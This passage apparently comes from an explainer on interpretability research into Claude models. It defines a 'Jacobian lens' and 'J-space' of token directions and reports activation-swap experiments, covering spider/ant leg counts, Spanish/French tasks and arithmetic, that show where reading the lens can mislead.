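*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

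Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the weights that score tokens gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. The *Jacobian lens* lists the tokens whose directions are strongest in an activation. The *J-space* is the set of vectors that can be built from a few token directions, usually no more than 25.

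The direction is labeled "spider" because that is the token it promotes, so the label is not a free choice. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model also uses this direction to reason about spiders. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8. When they swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

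The prediction of 6 depends on what "ant" means in English, so a successful swap is evidence that the model uses the direction much as a reader would expect. The swap could also have worked because the direction for "spider" happened to contain part of the direction for "8". But swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

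These directions make up only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues built separate vectors for such intermediate concepts by averaging activations, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. So a natural language autoencoder could explain 70% of an activation's variance and still leave out the part that matters most for the model's reasoning.

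A word in the lens may also have no effect on the task. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and then did various tasks, while the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
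| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, reason from it, continue the passage or detect the French sentence. The swap shows that the model wasn't using the word to continue the passage, though a researcher who only read the lens could have concluded that it was.

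Swaps show that a state can control an answer, but not that the model normally depends on it. Anthropic also reports that when its researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is evidence that the model relies on the J-space as a whole, though not that it relies on any particular word in it.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists words without showing how they are related. The list is still informative for some arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers, in the order a person would work them out. But swaps of number words often failed in a test of whether one swap would carry over to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the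 J-space, or that the lens may not match how the model represents them. So if the lens showed no 1 while a model added 36 and 59, that would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't carried a 1.
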